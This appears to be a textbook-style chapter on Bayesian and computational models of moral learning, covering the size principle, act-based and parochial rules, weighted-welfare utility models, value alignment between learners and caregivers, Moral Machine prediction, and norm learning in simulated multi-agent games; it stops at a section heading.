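People who learn a new rule tend to read it as act-based, meaning that it forbids causing an outcome but permits allowing it to happen. A consequence-based rule forbids both. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that the size principle explains this tendency. The proposal is an alternative to two established explanations, which attribute such distinctions to emotional reactions or to an innate moral grammar.

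Suppose villagers scold a boy for throwing apples into the well. The rule may be act-based and forbid only throwing them in, or consequence-based and also forbid walking past and leaving them there. Scolding throwers can never rule out the consequence-based rule, because throwing breaks both. But suppose that for every person who throws in an apple, two others see it and leave it there. The consequence-based rule then has three violations for each violation of the act-based rule, and if it were the real rule, it would be odd that nobody ever scolded a passer-by. One scolded thrower therefore favours the act-based rule by 3 to 1, and three favour it by 27 to 1.

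The same reasoning applies to the distinction between intended outcomes and side effects. As May explains, the outcomes people bring about intentionally are a subset of those they foresee. A pupil might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or might set off the fire alarm knowing that a classmate will cry. If adults' reprimands are all for the first kind of act, the size principle favours a rule that forbids only intentional harm. Lopez suggests that children get the necessary evidence in everyday life, since adults may scold a child more harshly for taking a friend's cookie than for failing to share one.

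Many everyday wrongs are omissions, however. May lists unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, and asks that a theory of moral learning explain wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle can accommodate wide rules. A single clear case, such as a scolding for leaving an apple in the well, would eliminate an act-based rule, because that rule gives the scolding a likelihood of 0. Whether children hear enough such cases, and for the right rules, is an empirical question about their experience.

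In the 2016 experiments, participants inferred that the rule was act-based after only one sample violation, in which someone intentionally caused the outcome. The size principle also favors the act-based rule, but only weakly after one violation, because its effect grows with repeated examples. In the apple example, a single thrower favors the act-based rule by 3 to 1. If people are much more confident than that after one violation, they must have expected an act-based rule beforehand.

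### Expectations learned from earlier rules

Ayars and Nichols (2017) argue in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people come to expect a new rule to be act-based because most of the rules they have learned are act-based. A learned expectation about what kind of rule is likely is called an overhypothesis, an idea Ayars and Nichols take from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For example, someone who has drawn marbles from several bags and found each bag to be all one colour will guess the colour of all the marbles in a new bag from the first one drawn.

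A hierarchical Bayesian model puts this into numbers by inferring individual rules and the general pattern behind them together. Suppose a learner has no idea what share of rules are act-based and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After learning n rules, k of which were act-based, the learner should expect the next to be act-based with this probability:

P(next rule is act-based) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

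If a learner's first three rules are all act-based, the probability that the next rule is act-based rises from 1/2 to 4/5. If all three are consequence-based, it falls to 1/5. After twenty act-based rules, it is 21/22, or about 95%, which is the prior for the twenty-first rule. Seeing one thrower scolded favors an act-based rule by 3 to 1 and raises the probability to 98%, so this learner needs very little evidence about the new rule itself.

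Ayars and Nichols tested the idea in three studies. In one, participants learned either three act-based or three consequence-based rules and then encountered a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than learning one. The formula above also predicts this, since the probability that the next rule is consequence-based is 2/3 after one such rule and 4/5 after three. In the last study, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict liability laws, under which people are at fault even for accidents. Those who had read about strict liability were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

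These results show that adults adjust their expectations about rules after a few examples. They are weaker evidence about how the bias arose, because an innate expectation could be just as open to revision. Ayars and Nichols therefore conclude only that people might acquire the bias this way. Their explanation also depends on most rules being act-based, and the unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays on May's list suggest that this majority may be smaller than it looks.

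### Whom a rule binds

A rule's scope also includes the people it applies to. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. Partington and colleagues call such norms parochial and call norms that apply to everyone inclusive. Many psychologists attribute parochial norms to a tribal bias, which leads people to treat whatever a group does as a rule for that group. In earlier experiments, children heard that creatures called Hibbles eat red berries and creatures called Glerks eat purple ones. Most of the children then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. Partington and colleagues suspected that ordinary statistical inference could produce parochial norms without a tribal bias, and designed an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

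The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, in most conditions a mixture of Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from one group (the target group), with the words "This is against the rule." The researchers randomly assigned each participant to an island where the target group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the population. Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule, including a ribbon-wearer from the target group, one from the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg who wore a ribbon. They then wrote down what they thought the rule was, and repeated the task with hats.

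The size principle predicts that answers will change with the size of the target group, but a tribal bias does not, because ribbons were equally common in both groups on every island. On an island with 20 Glerks and 80 Hibbles, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons, so "Glerks must not wear ribbons" has 7 possible violators and "nobody may wear ribbons" has 35. Each Glerk labelled a violator favours the narrow rule by 5 to 1, and four favour it by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. When the target group makes up 80% of the island, it has 28 of the 35 ribbon-wearers, so each violation favours the narrow rule by only 1.25 to 1, and four favour it by about 2.4 to 1.

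Partington and colleagues' own model gives the same odds. It contains two hypotheses, inclusive and parochial, and sets the relative size of the parochial one to the target group's share of the population. The third column of the table gives the model's predictions with equal priors. The fourth gives its predictions with a 70% prior for an inclusive rule, the value that would reproduce the adults' answers when there was only one group on the island. The last column counts a trial as narrow if the participant applied the rule to the target group but not to the other group or the visitor.

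| Target group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule after four violations | Predicted probability that the rule covers the other group, equal priors | The same, with a 70% prior for an inclusive rule | How often adults applied the rule to the other group | Trials with a narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | under 1% | 28% | 54% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 13% | 39% | 45% |
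| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 49% | 48% | 43% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 50% | 70% | 70% | 19% |

Participants read the rule narrowly less often as the target group grew, as the size principle predicts. The rules they wrote in their own words followed the same pattern. Of these, 30% were inclusive when the target group was smallest and 78% when it was the whole island. But the effect was smaller than the principle predicts. Even when the evidence favored a narrow rule by 625 to 1, adults still applied the rule to the other group 28% of the time.

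Partington and colleagues conclude that people reason in a Bayesian way but start with a bias towards inclusive rules. They suggest that the bias could be an overhypothesis, an expectation that norms apply to everyone unless one learns otherwise. People might instead give extra weight to inclusive rules after seeing the evidence, whenever those rules fit it.

However, no single prior fits all four conditions. A 70% prior on an inclusive rule matches the adults' answers in the 80% and 100% conditions but fails badly in the 20% condition, where the model would need prior odds of about 240 to 1. A mixture of two kinds of participant would fit better. If 28% of participants always assumed the rule was "no ribbons" and the rest followed the model with equal priors, the four figures would be 28, 32, 49 and 64%, fairly close to the results. This mixture is only a guess fitted to four numbers, but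 it shows that the averages cannot establish whether everyone leans mildly towards inclusive rules or a minority ignores the group sizes altogether.

The researchers repeated the experiment over video calls with 120 children aged five to eight, using only the 20% and 80% islands. Seven- and eight-year-olds read the rule narrowly in 33% of trials when the target group was small and 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% and 15% of trials, and most often applied the rule to everybody regardless of group size. But when children stated the rule in their own words, 45% of their answers were narrow on the 20% island and 31% on the 80% island. Partington and colleagues report that even the younger children who gave an interpretable answer showed some sensitivity to group size.

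Younger children seem to have the statistical ability. Three- and four-year-olds who watch someone pick blue flowers out of a box of mostly red circles infer that the person prefers blue flowers. Other studies suggest that children see preferences as specific to a person and norms as shared, which may be why they treat norms differently. Expecting norms to be shared is sensible for a learner who has to tell values from norms, and it would make a young child slow to conclude that only Glerks must go without ribbons.

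A learner needs some bias towards wide rules. When all the evidence comes from one group, a parochial rule fits at least as well as an inclusive one, so a learner with equal priors could never come to favour the inclusive rule. The size principle also favours an even narrower rule, "these four Glerks must not wear ribbons", over the rule for all Glerks by (7/4)⁴, or about 9 to 1. Xu and Tenenbaum had noticed that, in word learning too, a learner who gave every logically possible meaning the same prior would never generalise beyond the examples. The model avoids this result because its designers left such hypotheses out. It infers which of two rules is in force, while the designers supply the two rules, the division into groups, the equal priors and the population counts.

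### The case for an innate moral grammar

Defenders of a universal moral grammar hold that these distinctions are innate. John Mikhail, in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, tries to describe a mature person's system of moral knowledge. In Lopez's summary, Mikhail argues that people's judgments about trolley problems respond to ends, means, side effects and kinds of wrong such as battery (unwanted physical contact), and that it is implausible that people learn to track such abstract properties.

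*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) applies a statistical account of learning to several such distinctions, including the bias for act-based rules and the belief that some norms hold only for a particular group. Nichols treats the scarcity of explanation that nativists emphasise as evidence. If adults nearly always object to what a child does, and seldom to what a child lets happen, the pattern of objections supports a narrow rule that covers only actions.

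His learner still has to represent the candidate rules first, and the size principle does not explain where concepts such as agent, cause and intention come from. But those concepts are not specifically moral, since an observer also needs them to work out why a stranger is walking to the mill. Lopez accepts that children probably have some innate social and normative capacities, and denies only that they need an innate faculty specifically for morality.

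The timing of development is harder for the learning account to explain. According to research that Partington and colleagues review, children as young as three already have a subtle grasp of normative rules. In their own experiment, however, children's judgments were reliably sensitive to group size only from about age seven. These findings concern different distinctions, so they do not contradict each other. But evidence that seven-year-olds can infer a rule's scope statistically does not establish that three-year-olds did so. Nativists generally claim that learning is an improbable explanation of moral development, and proof that it is possible does not refute that claim.

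The rules in the experiments are also very simple. Ordinary morality includes self-defence, provocation, negligence and the duty to rescue, which require people to compare what someone did with what else they could have done. Partington and colleagues acknowledge that their findings about ribbons may not extend to rules that involve both the person acting and the person affected. There is good evidence that the learning account explains how people might narrow down a short list of possible readings of a rule, but much less evidence that it explains how they acquire the structure of a complicated rule.

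May suggests testing Nichols's account with artificial learners. If they failed to acquire moral rules under the conditions in which children do, that would count against the account. Success would be harder to interpret, because it would depend on how much of the hypothesis space the designer had specified in advance.

### Are the priors chosen after the fact?

A more general criticism of Bayesian models is that they can make almost any result look rational. A modeller can attribute a narrow reading of a rule to the size principle and a wide reading to a prior that favours wide rules. In the island experiment, for example, the model with equal priors missed the adults' answers by a wide margin, and the researchers then inferred a prior that would reduce the gap.

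Part of the theory was nevertheless testable. For any fixed prior that gives both rules some chance, shrinking the target group must make the narrow rule more probable, however strong the bias towards inclusive rules. If adults had given the same answers on every island, that would have counted against the theory. Five- and six-year-olds' judgments were roughly the same across islands, and Partington and colleagues reported this as a failure to find the predicted sensitivity.

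Researchers can also base a prior on evidence other than the data it is meant to explain. Ayars and Nichols did so by teaching participants particular kinds of rules and then checking how they interpreted the next one. Another safeguard is to estimate the prior in one condition and use it to predict results in the others. The table's 70% prior column does this, and its prediction is almost exact for the 80% island but far off for the 20% island. There is some reason to trust the theory about the direction in which people's judgments move, but its numbers need an explanation that nobody has tested.

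These safeguards do less to answer the objection about hypotheses. Partington and colleagues gave their model two rules, and when they scored whole trials, they excluded 12% of adults' trials and 22% of children's because the answers did not fit the scheme. Some children wrote down rules that were not in the model, such as that only certain Glerks must not wear hats, or that Glerks must not wear hats and Hibbles must. Such answers were rare, but they show that real learners consider more candidate rules than the modellers included.

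### Violations pointed out and violations merely seen

All these calculations assume that the examples come from within the rule's scope, which psychologists call strong sampling. A knowledgeable teacher who points out violations satisfies this assumption, because the rule determines whom the teacher can point to. Under weak sampling, examples turn up for reasons unrelated to the rule, and the learner finds out afterwards whether each one is a violation.

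People do seem to generalise differently depending on who chose the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum showed learners three examples of a new word, always of the same narrow kind. Learners generalised more narrowly when a teacher had picked the examples than when they had picked the examples themselves. The effect, measured in 14 adults, was about 1.5 standard deviations. Lewis and Frank, in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times. Their first attempt, with 195 participants, produced an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Across all five experiments, they confirmed that the source of the examples matters, but found a smaller effect than the original.

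How the examples were chosen matters a great deal to an ideal learner. Suppose a visitor to the island walks through the Glerk quarter and asks a guide about the first four ribbon-wearers she meets, and the guide says that each is breaking the rule. She now has the same four labelled Glerks as the participants who watched the video, but the rule had no influence on whom she met, and the guide would have given the same answers whether the rule covered only Glerks or everybody. The odds are therefore 1 to 1 instead of 625 to 1. She would learn far more by asking about one ribbon-wearing Hibble, because if the guide said that the Hibble was doing nothing wrong, she would know that the rule doesn't cover everybody.

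Even a small doubt about the source of the examples greatly weakens the evidence for the narrow rule. Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that the video showed only Glerks for some unrelated reason, such as the camera's position. Four violations then favour the narrow rule by about 10 to 1 instead of 625 to 1, and further examples with Glerks would add almost no evidence, because the camera's position would explain them equally well. Such doubts may partly explain why adults responded to group size much less than the model did.

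Without a guide, the visitor has to rely on other people's reactions. Suppose islanders object to only one violation in ten. A ribbon-wearing Hibble then has a 90% chance of passing without comment if the rule covers everybody, and a 100% chance if it covers only Glerks. Each Hibble who passes without comment favours the narrow rule by only 1.11 to 1, so the visitor must see 62 of them to get as much evidence as four examples in the video provide.

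If nobody objects, she has only the islanders' behaviour to go on, and it may mislead her. Suppose she expects 5% of people to wear a ribbon if a rule forbids it and 35% if none does. She sees all twenty Glerks, and seven wear ribbons. These observations favour there being no rule for Glerks by about 5,900 to 1. The seven ribbon-wearers, who are strong evidence against a rule here, would be strong evidence for one if someone pointed them out as violators.

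Many simulated learners watch other agents and have to infer norms from how often those agents comply. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan found that such a learner often concluded that a norm did not exist when it was merely hard to satisfy. A learner can also make the opposite mistake. If a designer collects data only in the Glerk quarter and programs the learner to treat every recorded violation as a random draw from the rule's scope, the learner will become nearly certain that the rule binds only Glerks, although nobody has checked what happens to a Hibble with a ribbon.

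## Inferring how much people value one another's welfare

Some moral questions are matters of degree, unlike whether a rule against throwing apples into the well covers an act. A villager with a job to fill may have to choose between her brother and a stranger who would do it better, and her choice depends on how much each person's interests count. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that some societies regard favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty. Children therefore have to learn how much different people's interests count in their own society, in a form that also applies to people they have not met yet. In the 2017 model, they learn how much weight to place on a few kinds of relationship, such as kinship and shared group membership, and use those weights to work out how much any particular person counts.

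### Utilities that include other people's welfare

The model begins with R_i(s), the welfare that agent i experiences in state s. Welfare can include pleasure, knowledge or freedom, but the model measures all of it on one scale. A selfish agent's utility is simply its own welfare:

U⁰_i(s) = R_i(s)

An agent who cares about others combines the selfish utilities of everyone affected:

U¹_i(s) = (1 − c_i) U⁰_i(s) + c_i Σ α_ij U⁰_j(s)

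The sum runs over every agent j other than i. The parameter c_i, between 0 and 1, sets how much agent i cares about others compared with itself. At 0 the agent is selfish, and at 0.5 it weighs its own welfare and that of others equally. The parameter α_ij, normally also between 0 and 1, is the weight that i places on j's welfare in particular.

The utility is recursive because the formula can take its own output as input. Replacing U⁰ with U¹ on the right-hand side gives a second-level utility, in which an agent also cares about what other people care about. A grandmother with this utility has a reason to help her daughter's friend, even if she places no weight on the friend directly, because the friend's welfare is part of her daughter's utility. The simulations use only the first level.

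The weight α plays the same role as ρ in the model of helping and hindering, but ρ could be negative, whereas the lowest weight a relationship can contribute here is 0. A moral theory of this kind can therefore make an agent indifferent to outsiders but not hostile to them. The basic model also leaves out rules about actions, such as a ban on lying regardless of the consequences. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues sketch a way to include them by subtracting a penalty from an agent's welfare when the agent breaks a rule it cares about.

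### Six principles

If a learner had to find a separate α for every pair of people, it would know nothing about how anyone values a newcomer. The model avoids this by deriving α from relationships:

α_ij = φ_ij + Σ w_i^p f^p(i, j)

The sum runs over principles, each corresponding to one kind of relationship. The function f^p(i, j) is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j, and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i^p is how much agent i cares about that relationship. There are five relationships and a sixth principle for the self, whose weight sets c_i to 1 − w_i^self. All six weights are positive and add up to 1. The term φ_ij stands for any personal feeling i has towards j that the principles do not explain, such as love or hatred.

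The table applies the formula to an imaginary villager with no special feelings towards anyone. Each of the last four columns adds up the weights of her relationships with one person.

| Principle | Whom it covers | Her weight | Unreliable brother | Trusted neighbour | Outsider | Outsider she trades favours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Herself | 0.50 | | | | |
| Kin | Relatives | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
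| In-group | People who share her group, such as a village or religion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| All people | Everyone else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Direct reciprocity | Particular people with whom she cooperates | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Indirect reciprocity | Fellow members of a wider cooperative community | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (α) | | | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

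A society of 20 people has 380 values of α, one for how much each person values the welfare of each other person. Describing each person by six weights instead takes only 120 numbers. If a woman's cousin joins the society, an observer who knows her weights can predict how she will treat him before seeing them interact.

### What one gift reveals

Suppose an actor can give up 2 units of welfare so that a relative gains 5. If she weights herself and others equally (c = 0.5), giving changes her utility by 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × α × 5, where α is her weight on the relative. The change is +1 if α is 0.8 and −0.5 if α is 0.2. Under Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1, her probability of giving is 73% in the first case and 38% in the second.

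One gift therefore favours the higher weight by about 1.9 to 1. A refusal would favour the lower weight by about 2.3 to 1, and five gifts in a row would favour the higher one by 27 to 1. (The example lets α take any value. In the full model, with half the total weight on the self, the principles alone could give a relative at most 0.5.)

A choice that both hypotheses predict does little to distinguish them, as with the bystander at the switch. If the relative stood to gain 50 units instead of 5, the actor would give with at least 98% probability under either weight.

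A gift to a relative is also consistent with several principles. The giver may care about kin, everyone in her village, or people in general. To find out which, the observer has to see how she treats people who share only some of these relationships with her. If she refuses to make the same sacrifice for an unrelated neighbour, kinship becomes the more likely explanation.

### Learning about a person from their group

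The learner gains further evidence from the fact that people in a group tend to have similar values. In the model, each person's weights come from a distribution for their group:

W_i ~ Normal(W^g, Σ^g)

W_i is the list of person i's six weights, W^g is the average list for group g, and Σ^g describes how much members differ from that average. After drawing the weights, the model rescales them to be positive and add up to 1. This is another hierarchical Bayesian model, in which the learner knows neither the individual weights nor the group average at the start.

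A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose a learner has worked out that the weight villagers place on their kin's welfare averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A few choices by a villager she hardly knows suggest a weight of 0.10, but with so little evidence the error in that figure has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best estimate averages the two figures in inverse proportion to their variances, which gives 0.26, so the learner mostly assumes that the villager is like the others. If the standard deviation among villagers were 0.20, the estimate would be 0.14, much closer to what the villager's own choices suggest.

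This reasoning is efficient if the learner has divided people into the right groups. It is also a form of stereotyping, because someone with unusual values will look conventional until the learner has seen a lot of their behaviour.

### The simulated society

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference in a simulated society of 20 agents. The agents belonged to two groups of ten, and each agent had one relative. In some decisions, an actor could lose A units of welfare so that someone else gained A + B. In others, the actor chose whether one person should receive A units or another should receive A + B. The researchers drew new values of A and B for each decision, so hardly any two decisions were alike. A learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own relatives and members of its own group.

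The learner could see who was related to whom and who belonged to which group. It could not see the reciprocal relationships, and had to infer them along with the weights. What it learned quickly and slowly was as follows:

| What the learner inferred | Speed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of relatives and in-group members | Fast | Most observed decisions were theirs |
| Weights of out-group members | Slow, with much uncertainty left | The learner rarely saw them act |
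| Who belongs to the cooperative community | Fast | Membership is one fact about each agent |
| Who has a direct reciprocal relationship with whom | Slow, with more errors | Such relationships are rare and specific to a pair |

The last two rows differ partly because of how many facts have to be inferred. Membership of the cooperative community involves 20 yes-or-no facts, and everything an agent does towards other members is evidence about whether it belongs. Direct reciprocity involves 190 possible pairs, and a decision that affects one pair reveals little about the rest.

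Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe such evidence as sparse and noisy. It is sparse in that 500 decisions average just over one for each of the 380 actor-recipient pairs. But 500 decisions also average 25 per agent, with only six weights to estimate for each agent, and 2,000 decisions average 100 per agent. Evidence is scarce mainly about the out-group, because the learner sees a skewed sample of decisions.

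In each observation, the learner also knows what else the actor could have done and exactly how much welfare everyone stood to gain or lose, whereas a child who sees her mother lend a neighbour a ladder knows neither. The choices also aren't especially noisy, because the researchers set β to 5 and drew A from a distribution with a mean of 10. If an actor with c = 0.5 must award 10 units to one of two people, and her weight on one of them is 0.1 higher, she will choose that person 92% of the time, compared with 62% if β were 1.

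The learner inferred the weights, the group averages and the reciprocal relationships. The researchers supplied the six principles, the kin and group relationships, the amounts of welfare, the priors and the rule by which agents choose. The simulation shows that this information is enough for a learner to recover a moral theory whose form it has been given. It doesn't show how much the group averages helped, because the researchers did not run the same test on a learner without them.

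Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. A machine that had to learn every α directly would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much built-in structure might be unable to represent the values people hold. They give several examples of what their own structure leaves out. A parent may rightly favour her own child at home but not while supervising a school trip, whereas the model's weights are the same in every setting. The model also cannot express the idea that people should be rewarded in proportion to their effort.

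### Adopting the values of others

So far the learner has only worked out what other people value. A child also comes to hold values of her own, and she need not adopt everything she understands. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explain this step with two preferences about which values to hold. Under external alignment, learners move their weights towards those of the people they care about. They choose the weights w_L that maximise this quantity:

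U_external(w_L) = − Σ α_Li Σ (w_L^p − w_i^p)²

The outer sum runs over other people i and the inner sum over principles p. The squared term measures how far the learner L is from person i on one principle, and α_Li is how much the learner currently cares about that person. For fixed values of α_Li, the solution is a weighted average:

w_L^p = Σ α_Li w_i^p / Σ α_Li

Suppose a girl places a weight of 0.9 on her mother and 0.3 on a neighbour. If the mother's weight on the in-group is 0.4 and the neighbour's is 0.2, the girl adopts a weight on the in-group of (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 1.2 = 0.35. Since she now cares about the in-group, she cares more about its other members, so their values count in her average the next time she revises her own. In this way, a child who starts out attached only to her mother can absorb the values of a whole village.

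In the simulation, each of the 20 agents acted as caregiver to one learner. Learners who were strongly attached to their caregiver (a high φ) adopted the caregiver's weights almost unchanged, while those who were weakly attached ended up close to their group's average. The researchers then added a moral exemplar with impartial values. The more strongly learners felt about the exemplar, the closer their values came to the exemplar's.

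The same mechanism can make values narrower, because the formula has no term for whether the admired person's values are good. Followers of a charismatic demagogue who cares only about the in-group move towards caring only about the in-group themselves, just as followers of a saint become more impartial.

An average also cannot lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. If nobody in a village places a weight of more than 0.1 on people in general, no learner will reach 0.2 by external alignment. The model therefore needs another mechanism to explain how a society can come to hold values that none of its members held before.

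### Revising values to fit one's feelings

That mechanism is internal alignment, by which learners adjust their principles to fit their feelings about particular people. They choose weights that maximise this quantity:

U_internal(w_L) = − Σ [α_Li − Σ w_L^p f^p(L, i)]²

The first term in the brackets is how much the learner values person i, including any personal feeling φ. The second is how much she would value that person under the new weights alone. A learner with no personal feelings has no inconsistency to remove, so she keeps her old weights.

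Suppose a villager uses only two principles, with a weight of 0.3 on the in-group and 0.1 on all people, and ignore for now the requirement that her weights add up to 1. She knows four neighbours, whom she values at 0.4 each, and four outsiders, whom she values at 0.1 each. She then becomes close to one of the outsiders, with φ = 0.4, which raises his value to her from 0.1 to 0.5. The average value of the four outsiders is now 0.2, and the weights that best fit her values are 0.2 on all people and 0.2 on the in-group. She still values her neighbours at 0.4, but she now gives outsiders she has never met a weight of 0.2, twice what she gave them before the friendship.

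Hatred has the opposite effect. If she had started with a weight of 0.4 on all people and none on the in-group, and then came to hate one of the outsiders with φ = −0.4, the best fit would be 0.3 on all people and 0.1 on the in-group, so all outsiders would count for less because she hates one of them. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a crime victim who turns against the offender's whole group.

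In their simulations, the effect depended on which relationships the learner shared with the loved or hated person.

| Person the learner loves or hates | Effect of love on a learner with narrow values | Effect of hatred on a learner with impartial values |
|---|---|---|
| In-group member | Weight moves from kin to the in-group | Weight narrows to kin and direct reciprocity |
| Outsider in the cooperative community | Weight moves to indirect reciprocity | Weight moves from all people to the in-group |
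| Outsider who is not in that community | Weight moves to all people | Weight moves away from all people only |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ran the process over many generations, each learning from the one before. All agents started with narrow values, and in every generation some of them formed an attachment to a person other than their caregiver. When 25% of agents formed these attachments at random, impartial values were dominant after three generations. At 15% the change took many generations, and at 5% there was very little change. When agents formed attachments in proportion to how often they met someone, impartial values took about ten generations to overtake narrow ones, even at 25%. With internal alignment switched off, attachments had almost no effect.

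A society that started with impartial values kept them, even when nearly all new attachments were within the in-group. The researchers call this a moral ratchet. Impartial people already value their neighbours, so befriending one creates no inconsistency. However, that simulation included only positive attachments. Hatred narrowed impartial values in the tests on single learners, so the ratchet depends on people forming friendships and no enmities.

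The prediction of moral progress also depends on how people deal with inconsistency. A father with homophobic views who learns that his son is gay may come to care more about people in general. He may instead make an exception for his son, love him less, or live with the contradiction. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention all these responses, but their simulations include only the first. The simulations therefore show what would follow if people revised their principles this way, but not how often people do so.

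They also suggest that machines could learn values as the model's children do. An artificial agent could infer people's values without adopting them, for example by predicting that a villager will favour her brother without favouring him itself. If it also adopted values by external alignment, its designer would have to choose whom it cares about at the start. That choice would determine whose values it adopted, and no amount of evidence about what people value would settle the choice.

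### A test on the Moral Machine

The 2017 paper contains simulations but no data from people. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied some of the earlier paper's ideas to the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. In each of a session's 13 dilemmas, the visitor decides whether the car should stay on course and kill one set of characters or swerve and kill another. The twenty kinds of character include old men, pregnant women, doctors, criminals and dogs. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or on a red light.

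The characters are strangers to the visitor, so kinship and reciprocity do not come into it. Kim and colleagues replaced the six principles with features of the dilemma. They described each outcome by 24 counts, covering the characters and factors such as the number of people crossing on red, and converted these into 18 abstract features such as "female", "old" and "non-human". Two old men, for example, add 2 to "old". An outcome's utility is the weighted sum of its features:

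u = Σ w_k × (amount of feature k)

The probability of choosing to swerve depends on the difference in utility between the two outcomes, as in Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1. As before, each person's weights come from a normal distribution around a group average. The new model also learns how much members of the group differ and which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, the learner can use evidence about one weight to help estimate the other.

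Kim and colleagues tested the model on the first 13 decisions of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. They sampled between 4 and 128 of these respondents, treated them as one group, trained the model on each person's first eight decisions and used it to predict the other five. They compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | Describes outcomes by | Weights | Accuracy as respondents are added |
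|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and situational factors | One set for everybody | Improves |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everybody | Improves |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, learned from that person alone | Does not improve |
| Hierarchical model | 18 abstract features | A separate set for each person, with a shared group distribution | Improves consistently |

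The hierarchical model and benchmark 3 both give each person separate weights, so the difference in their performance shows how much the hierarchy helps. Eight yes-or-no decisions are too few to determine 18 weights, so a learner that considers each person in isolation has to rely heavily on its prior. The hierarchical model supplements those decisions with what it has learned about everyone else. Kim and colleagues found that the hierarchy improved performance, but they compared the models in a graph and did not give a number for the improvement.

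*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) later tested how well models could predict decisions from the same website. It analysed about 12.5 million decisions in which a car with no passengers had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A model that gave every character equal value predicted 57.1% of the decisions not used to fit it. Giving each kind of character its own value raised this to 73.2%, and adding penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally raised it to 76.3%. A neural network reached 77.4%, and the simpler model nearly matched it after the researchers added six missing features.

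These figures help to explain why a structured model can work well in a small sample, but they do not measure the benefit of a hierarchy, because all the models behind them used one set of values for everybody. The neural network overtook the simpler models only with more than about 100,000 decisions, whereas Kim and colleagues never trained on more than 1,024. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), a follow-up by the same researchers, compared a network with more than 3,000 parameters to a choice model with 22. When the designers' assumptions about what matters are roughly right, a model needs much less data, but a flexible learner with enough data can find patterns that those assumptions exclude.

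The Moral Machine test supports the idea that a learner can better predict a person's moral choices by learning about that person's group. It provides little evidence about the six principles, which the new model did not use, or about alignment, since nobody in the test adopted anyone's values. Kim and colleagues also trained and tested the model on the same kind of dilemma. They suggest checking whether weights learned from one kind of dilemma can predict choices in another, which would be closer to what children do when they apply a moral theory to a new situation.

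Their data also included how long people took to decide, which is further evidence about what they value. The 1,727 respondents from the United States, who made 22,451 decisions, tended to answer more slowly the closer the model's predicted odds were to 50–50. The model had not used response times to infer their values, so this pattern gives it some independent support. Kim's 2018 thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, then uses response times as direct evidence of values. They could help to distinguish people with strong preferences from people who choose carefully, because a quick decision suggests that the person found one option clearly better.

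## Learning norms by watching simulated agents

Each observation in the Moral Machine is a moral choice, and the island video labelled every violation. An agent that joins an existing community sees unlabelled behaviour, and only some of it reflects a rule, because its neighbours also walk, eat and clean for their own reasons. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built a learner for this situation and tested it in their world of apple fields, territories and a slowly polluted river.

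### Games with shared norms

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own reward function, and the next state depends on what all of them do. The norm-augmented Markov game of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan adds a set of candidate norms and gives every agent a prior over which of them are in force. Norm ν is in force if agents comply with it nearly all the time:

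(1 / HM) Σ (1 − ν(h)) ≥ 1 − ε

The sum runs over the H steps of the game and its M agents. The history h is what an agent has seen and done so far, and ν(h) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. ε is the largest share of violations at which the norm still holds. Because this definition refers only to behaviour, an agent can learn a norm without seeing anyone punished.

Norms in the game are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition forbids actions with a certain effect, such as stepping onto a cell that holds apples and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents normally plan to collect apples without breaking the prohibitions they believe in. When something triggers an obligation, they plan to meet its goal instead, then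 return to collecting apples.

The learner assumes that all the other agents share one set of norms and already know it. This is false whenever others are still learning, but it means the learner does not have to work out what each agent believes about the rules. It also lets the learner pool evidence from different agents. If a farmer and a cleaner both stay off a neighbour's land, the learner treats their behaviour as evidence for the same norm.

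### The update rule

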